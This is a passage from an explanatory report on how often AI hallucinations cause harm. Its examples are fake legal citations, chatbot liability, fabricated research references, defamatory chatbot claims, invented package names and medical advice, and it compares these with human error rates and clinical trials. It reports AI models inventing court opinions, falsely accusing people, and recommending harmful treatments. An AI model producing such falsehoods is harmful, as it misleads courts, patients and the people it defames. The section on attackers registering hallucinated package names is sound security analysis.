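The database can't settle this because it usually doesn't identify the model. The legal-data company Vaquill downloaded the entries on 12 October and found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Some of the named tools were products sold to lawyers, so avoiding general chatbots isn't enough protection.

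Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These shares don't show which group is more careless, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most people in the US can't afford a lawyer, so they unsurprisingly turn to cheap AI tools.

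The natural denominator for an error rate would be all filings prepared with AI, which courts don't count. The share of errors that the database misses is also unknown. An invented case never enters the record if nobody looks it up, the party quietly withdraws it, or the judge ignores it. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

Other trackers use different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, counting both suspected and confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments. That count covers any problem with AI tools, not only made-up citations. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a victim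 statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

### Penalties, and one case from filing to ruling

Many of Charlotin's entries end in a warning. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a payment of more than $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000. Outcomes in some of the better-known US cases vary widely:

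| Case | Outcome for the lawyers |
|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 |

Courts can also remove a lawyer from a case, and Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that this happened to a California attorney. People who represent themselves may lose their case. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed one such litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's costs.

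Penalties don't reliably reflect how serious the original error was, because judges also punish what lawyers do afterward. Crabill, for example, falsely blamed an intern. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

*Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, shows how an error can grow. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited subscription for legal research, so one of them used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their reply cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by their reply and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT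 had also written.

On 22 June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel found that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He also dismissed Mata's claim, because Mata had sued too late. The invented cases wasted the court's time and damaged the lawyers' reputations, but Mata would probably have lost without them.

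### Companies that had to pay

*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) singles out *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot, for its simplicity. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay him about C$800. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, but the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology.

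According to the newsletter *Why do AI models hallucinate*, Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department in 2025 that cited non-existent academic papers and attributed invented quotations to a real judge, whose name it misspelled. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department kept the report's recommendations after the firm corrected the references. Some of the text therefore had a false basis, but this does not show that the advice was wrong.

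The same newsletter says that EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations were found to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) links that finding to GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker and benefits from the publicity. Broken and misattributed citations can also be human errors, so these counts may include errors that aren't hallucinations.

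Customers and outside readers find these cases. A customer who accepts a chatbot's wrong refusal leaves no record, and neither does a company that misreads its market because of errors in a private report. Calculating how often such harm occurs would require the total number of customer conversations or AI-assisted reports, which companies have little reason to publish. The sums known so far are small for the firms involved.

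### Fabricated references in published research

Fabrication rates are easier to measure in research papers than in any other domain, because auditors can collect millions of references and look each one up. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors. That result is now dated and covers unchecked model output, whereas the 2026 audits measure what reaches publication.

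The most conservative large audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz and colleagues checked the 97 million references that had a working identifier in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the cited title wasn't in the major databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

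This method probably misses a great many fake references. It excludes nearly a quarter of all references because they have no usable identifier, and invented references are especially likely to lack one. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated precision (the share of flagged references that were fake) but not recall (the share of fake references that were flagged).

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in four archives and measured how many they couldn't find. Some titles couldn't be found even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or missing database entries, so the team counted only the excess over the earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If the trend continued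 to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

The two audits' results are hard to reconcile. For PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also used, the second method gives about 8,100 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in just over three years. The excess would also include the effect of any other change that made titles harder to find, such as more citations of obscure sources. But it was larger in papers and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which is some evidence that AI is the main cause. Neither audit can show that a model invented a particular reference, and paper mills, which sell authorship of fake papers, are another possible source.

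Smaller audits rely more on manual checks. The table compares their results with the two large ones.

| Audit | What it covered | Affected papers | Fabricated share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% | 0.004% (2023 to early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | – | 0.27% |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% | – |
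| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | – |
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models, 2025–26 | 8% (4 papers) | 0.14% |

Naddaf and Quill's figure is a minimum, because they manually checked only the 100 publications that an automatic tool rated most suspicious. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference.

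*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that automatic counts of fabricated citations can be unreliable. In January, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in the 50 papers he examined were phantoms. In November, he corrected this to 0.14%. His first program had extracted references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text broke genuine identifiers. None of the 939 citations it had labelled as phantoms matched a fabricated reference. When he read the papers' source files and checked doubtful entries by hand, he found 13 fabrications, most of which were missing from the first version. Nine combined parts of real works. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper but invented its authors and added "with GPT-4" to its title.

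Commercial and free checking tools can also flag valid references. When Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, the most sensitive caught 32 of the 33 faulty ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 valid ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, reports that manual checks reduced 464 suspected references to 30 hallucinated ones. Even so, the number at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Manually checked counts therefore also show a rise, but they are well below the most alarming figures.

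### Whether false references come with false findings

None of these audits tested whether the papers' conclusions were true. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* calls this the more interesting question and says it remains unanswered. The organizers of that conference, NeurIPS, told Fortune (2026) that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have used a model only to format the bibliography.

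Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a real preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The journal corrected the reference, and a co-author said the error hadn't affected the paper's conclusions. Chris Graf of the publisher Springer Nature says that such cases exist but that hallucinated references more often reflect wider problems with a paper. However, he sees papers that somebody has already reported, and these may be worse than average.

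The harm a fabricated reference does depends on its role in the paper. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Resnik and Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that a false citation can amount to false data when the paper analyses the citations themselves, as in a literature review. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, so fabrication was more common where a false reference is most likely to affect a conclusion.

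The consequences for authors have been uneven. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. Two former editors of medical journals want every such paper retracted, while Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental. Some journals are stricter before publication. The editor of one political-economy journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references.

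### People falsely described or quoted

In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters could show no damage. The case shows why such suits are difficult, since a false claim may cause no legal injury if its only reader checks it.

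Companies can be liable when their chatbots' false statements spread. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The claim appeared on the company's own account, where many people could read it.

Invented quotations are easier to find because they are published. Techdirt published a complaint by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, about the website News-USA Today. In two months the site had quoted five invented EFF experts, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales". Richman attributes such articles to publishers that use AI because it is cheaper than paying journalists. He can be certain that the experts are invented, since the EFF knows its own staff, but only the site's operators know how they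 produced the articles.

These cases come to light when the victim or the victim's employer happens to see the text. Most chatbot conversations are private, so the share that goes unrecorded is probably very large. Calculating a rate would require counting all answers and articles that make claims about identifiable people. Quoting an invented expert mostly misleads readers and uses the EFF's name without permission, while a false accusation of a crime could lead to someone losing their job.

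### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. A model that writes code may include a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent.

The first part of this, that models invent package names, is well established. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 for *We Have a Package for You!*, and almost 20% of the packages in the generated code didn't exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. Many of the invented names came up again when the researchers repeated a request, which makes them predictable. The rates are out of date, but models released in 2025 still made errors of this general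 kind on HalluHard's coding tasks.

Evidence of attacks is much weaker. In the best-documented cases up to 2025, security researchers registered the names themselves. One uploaded an empty package and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, some of which may have been automatic. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that criminals have profited from one. Attacks are hard to confirm because criminals have long used names that resemble those of popular packages. A registry can remove a harmful package without learning whether its author took the name from a chatbot or from a common typing mistake. A count of removed packages would therefore include many that have nothing to do with AI and miss any that remain undiscovered.

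### Medical errors and injured patients

Most of the alarming medical figures come from tests. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested five models on questions about orthodontics, and no patient was treated on the basis of their answers. Under a permissive definition, 449 of the 500 responses (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination. A stricter rule for citations lowered the count to 371 by excluding 78 responses that had counted as hallucinations only because the researchers couldn't assess a citation.

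According to a CBC report from May 2026, reposted on home.social, auditors in Ontario found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in the output of AI note-taking tools for doctors. The errors appeared during the province's procurement process. A false statement could enter a patient's record, and a later doctor might rely on it, but these errors are not evidence that anyone has been injured.

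To confirm that a hallucination injured a patient, a doctor has to learn that the patient used a chatbot or that software wrote the notes, establish that the information was false, and rule out other causes. Few cases will meet all these conditions, so a short list of confirmed injuries is weak evidence that injuries are rare. The number of medical decisions that people make with a chatbot's help is also unknown, so the rate of injury can't be calculated from such a list.

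The clearest published case is a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. Eichenberger and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The chatbot's role is less certain than the injury because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. Bromide can replace chloride for some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have acted on a true statement in the wrong context rather than an invented one.

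## Are the harms overstated? Human baselines and trials of net effect

Case records show that false answers sometimes do serious harm, but seldom show whether people would have done better without the model. Some experts think the worry about hallucination is exaggerated. They make several different claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The simplest argument that the harms are overstated is that hallucinations have become rare. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in 3.4% of a model's responses to Kenyan clinicians and called them uncommon. Another argument compares models with people. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suspects that models hallucinate less than humans, though "in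 more surprising ways". He said that this depended on how you measure it, and his larger point was that hallucinations wouldn't keep AI from reaching human-level intelligence. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports his claim as applying only to well-defined factual settings.

Others argue that users catch most hallucinations, or that other mistakes matter more. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, makes both arguments about programming. In medicine, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, find that models do more potential damage by leaving things out. They also ask what models should be compared with, because a patient who can't see a specialist may otherwise get no specialist advice.

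On the other side, Wu and colleagues also argue that systems that are usually right earn trust, which makes the remaining errors harder to notice, and that nobody can review every recommendation when a system produces them in huge numbers. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, warn that models state falsehoods with great confidence. Checking also takes time, and Willison often hears programmers complain that reviewing every line of a model's code takes longer than writing it themselves.

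### Rare for some models and some tasks

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Recent models differ widely on identical questions. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, five models gave 24 answers each. Reviewers found hallucinations in none of the answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, five from Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and nine from DeepSeek-V3.2. They rated no answer as more than a low safety risk. GPT-5.4 Thinking's true hallucination rate could still be well above zero, since a model with a rate of 12% would have about a 5% chance of giving 24 answers without a hallucination.

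So the best models rarely hallucinate on ordinary questions, as the figures from everyday ChatGPT use also suggest. But hallucinations are not rare in weaker models or on specialist questions that need citations.

### Doctors' errors and models' errors

The most detailed comparison with people is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covers 100 hospital stays in San Francisco for which a physician had already written a summary. GPT-4 Turbo wrote another summary of each stay from the same notes. Physicians who didn't know which summary was which then checked both against the notes and rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7.

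| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| All errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average potential harm of an error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average potential harm of a whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors that could cause permanent harm, all 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |

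The model invented things about as often as the physicians did, and the difference in the first row could easily be chance. Some of the physicians' apparent inventions may have been true, because they could have known things that nobody had written down. The similar rates give Amodei some support, but only if hallucination is defined narrowly as invention. Inaccuracies also lack support in the source, and adding the first two rows gives 1.16 unsupported statements per summary for the model and 0.96 for the physicians.

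The model's errors were no more harmful on average than human errors, but it made more of them. Its summaries therefore had over twice the potential for harm, though both averages were below the level that the scale describes as distress or inconvenience. The reviewers judged potential harm and did not follow any patients.

Other comparisons disagree about whether models or clinicians are more accurate. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) found that models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than medical experts. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) reported a higher correctness score for physicians (4.90 out of 5) than for the model (4.52). In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (April 2025), a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, physicians and the model scored about the same on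 correctness. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, which were less complete.

Asgari and colleagues, who were developing a note-writing product, claim to have reduced major errors below the human rate. They tried 18 ways of producing notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, mostly by changing GPT-4's instructions, and had doctors check every sentence. One of the best versions produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. An earlier study found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note.

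This comparison counts only the model's major errors but human errors of every size. With minor errors included, that version had 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note, which is still better than the human figures. But different people marked the errors in the two studies, and "error" may cover more than hallucination. The developers had also refined their instructions by testing them on the same kind of transcript, so the model would probably do worse on new consultations.

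The results depended on those instructions. Across 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 with an earlier version to 25 when the team used a chain-of-thought prompt that made GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, which added another step where errors could enter.

The human baseline also depends on which humans are assessed. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of academic training provide much of the primary care. When Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from a chain of clinics, the physicians found a safety concern in 37% of the officers' initial notes and harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the model's responses. The tasks differed, since the officers examined patients while the model commented on their notes, but the gap is large. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites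 a study in Rwanda in which leading models outscored local clinicians on written cases by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

The claim that people err as often is therefore stronger for an overworked clinic with no specialist than for a San Francisco hospital. But equal error rates wouldn't settle who should be liable for the errors. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, defend a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI overviews. They argue that a company would be liable for the same errors if human writers it hired had made them, and that exempting AI would reward companies for replacing those writers.

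### Omissions against inventions

An answer can contain only true statements and still omit an important fact. Asgari and colleagues counted both false statements and omissions, and classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
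| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

This table has evidence for both sides. A hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, and the paper concludes that hallucinations are more likely to affect care. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The share of hallucinations that were major, 44%, is the figure needed to judge how seriously to take a known hallucination, and the counts are needed to decide what to fix first.

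About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, in which the note contradicted what was said in the consultation. These are particularly hard to deal with later, because a reader who wasn't there can't tell which version is true.

NOHARM, the benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, tests models' medical advice on 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A model's advice is potentially harmful if it recommends a bad action (commission) or fails to recommend a good one (omission).

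Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors.

The 80% needs some qualification, because the automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Commission also differs from hallucination, since a model can recommend the wrong drug without making a false statement, or omit a test because it has wrongly concluded that the patient doesn't need one. NOHARM shows that missing advice is more common than bad advice, but not how much of either comes from hallucination.

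*IatroBench* (2026) points the same way. All six models it tested had higher average scores for harm by omission than by commission. For GPT-5.2, the scores were 1.13 and 0.09. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but an Opus model also did the scoring and may have favoured its own style of answer. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, 19 reported incomplete answers and 10 reported hallucinations or similar inventions. (These are counts of studies, so they don't show how often either occurred.)

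The evidence supports the claim that omissions are a larger problem than hallucinations in medical advice and medical notes, but it doesn't show that hallucinations are less harmful than people thought. The comparison also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. An answer that fails to mention the emergency department leaves a patient no worse off if they would have stayed at home anyway, but it could do as much damage as an invented answer if they would have called a doctor.

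### Code that fails when it runs

Willison argues that running a program exposes invented functions at once, and calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free". The programmer can fix the faulty line or return the error message to the model, and a coding agent may do this without being asked.

Willison also says that code that runs may still be wrong, and that a model's code is hard to doubt because it usually looks good, with sensible names and convincing comments. He recommends trying out every program by hand, as one should with a colleague's work. Krycho picks out the same passages in a rejoinder, *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. Its title suggests that Willison's ranking can also serve as a warning, since the ranking implies that mistakes that don't show up on the first run are more dangerous.

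The claim is right about most invented functions, for people who run the code. The exceptions include invented package names that an attacker has registered and false beliefs about what a real function does. A check's existence isn't enough to extend the argument to other work. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but a brief can still reach the court if the lawyer doesn't.

### People working with a model

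Whether a model helps depends on what its users do with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical situations, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used the 2024 models GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

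When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People with a model correctly identified what to do next less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

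The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions on users' final lists were correct, so users chose only slightly better than chance.

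The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In one conversation, the model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. But most of the gap between 95% and 35% came from communication between users and the models, and much of it could have remained even if the models had never hallucinated.

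People with medical training can do far better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, which may explain much of the difference between them and the public.

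Wu and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which 101 practising physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations from the model. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model. Their main mistake was relying on the model too little, whereas most warnings about hallucination are meant to prevent overreliance.

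### Trials in working clinics

The strongest test of net effect is to let clinicians use a fallible model with real patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes and comments on possible errors. The version in its main trials used GPT-4o and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

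In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error every 14. In follow-up calls, however, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. All the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, except one at Nairobi County.

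Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes directly in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result leaned in the tool's favour instead, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to 1 more is plausible. A large change in treatment failures in either direction is therefore unlikely. The trial was too small to rule out rare,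 severe harm.

Reviewers did prefer the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. They also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and 4.2% as somewhat or wholly unsafe. Clinicians followed the alert fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. As in the NOHARM experiment, clinicians seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

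The safety review of an earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, found hallucinations in 50 of the 1,469 responses. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Harmful recommendations, usually for an unsuitable drug, were more common, appearing in 115 responses. Clinicians included 67 of these recommendations in their final notes, in whole or in part. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. On this count it did more good than harm, and a follow-up found no injured patients. But clinicians accepted 58% of the harmful advice, even though they changed nothing in 62% of all the records.

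Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over three months. If the reviewed records were typical, harmful advice reached about 1,700 final notes, and the tool reduced a risk in about 2,900. A single doctor who gave bad advice at the same rate would affect far fewer people.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt ratings based on notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients, read a model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

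The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It didn't significantly increase the number of illnesses found.

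The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Their review therefore did little to separate good advice from bad, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as possibly flawed.

The error reductions at Penda may overstate the benefit to patients if better notes don't always mean better care. There is reasonable evidence that benefits outweigh harms for documentation and for trained people solving difficult cases on paper. This remains unproven for patients' health, and the evidence is against it for members of the public diagnosing themselves with 2024 models.

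### The cost of checking

A model saves no time overall if checking its output takes longer than the writing time it saves. In the randomized trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues found a median consultation time of 11 minutes in both groups, with any increase in the AI group probably no more than a minute. This covers the whole visit, so time spent reading alerts could have replaced time spent on something else. Illingworth's figure of two to ten minutes for checking written claims is only one experienced user's estimate. Asgari and colleagues used 50 doctors to check their notes sentence by sentence, an approach they call expensive and unsustainable.

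Light checking can still improve a model's output. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomized trial with simulated cases, clinicians who worked with a model's draft produced the best documents, averaging 7.8 out of 10 for discharge summaries and 8.0 for referrals. Documents produced by the model alone scored worst on most measures.

In the San Francisco study, the model made 2.91 errors per summary and physicians made 1.82. A physician reviewing the model's draft would therefore have to correct roughly 37% of its errors, and add none, to match the average error count of physicians writing alone. Clinicians in the Kenyan safety review kept 42% of the harmful recommendations out of their final notes. That rate would be just enough here, although rejecting bad advice and correcting a summary are different tasks.

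In the model's summaries, 60% of the errors were omissions, which a reviewer can't find by reading the draft alone. Suppose a discharge summary takes a doctor 20 minutes, 12 to read the notes and 8 to write. A draft saves most of the writing time, but a doctor who hasn't treated the patient still needs 12 minutes to read the notes and find what is missing. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week may notice the omission in a minute or two.
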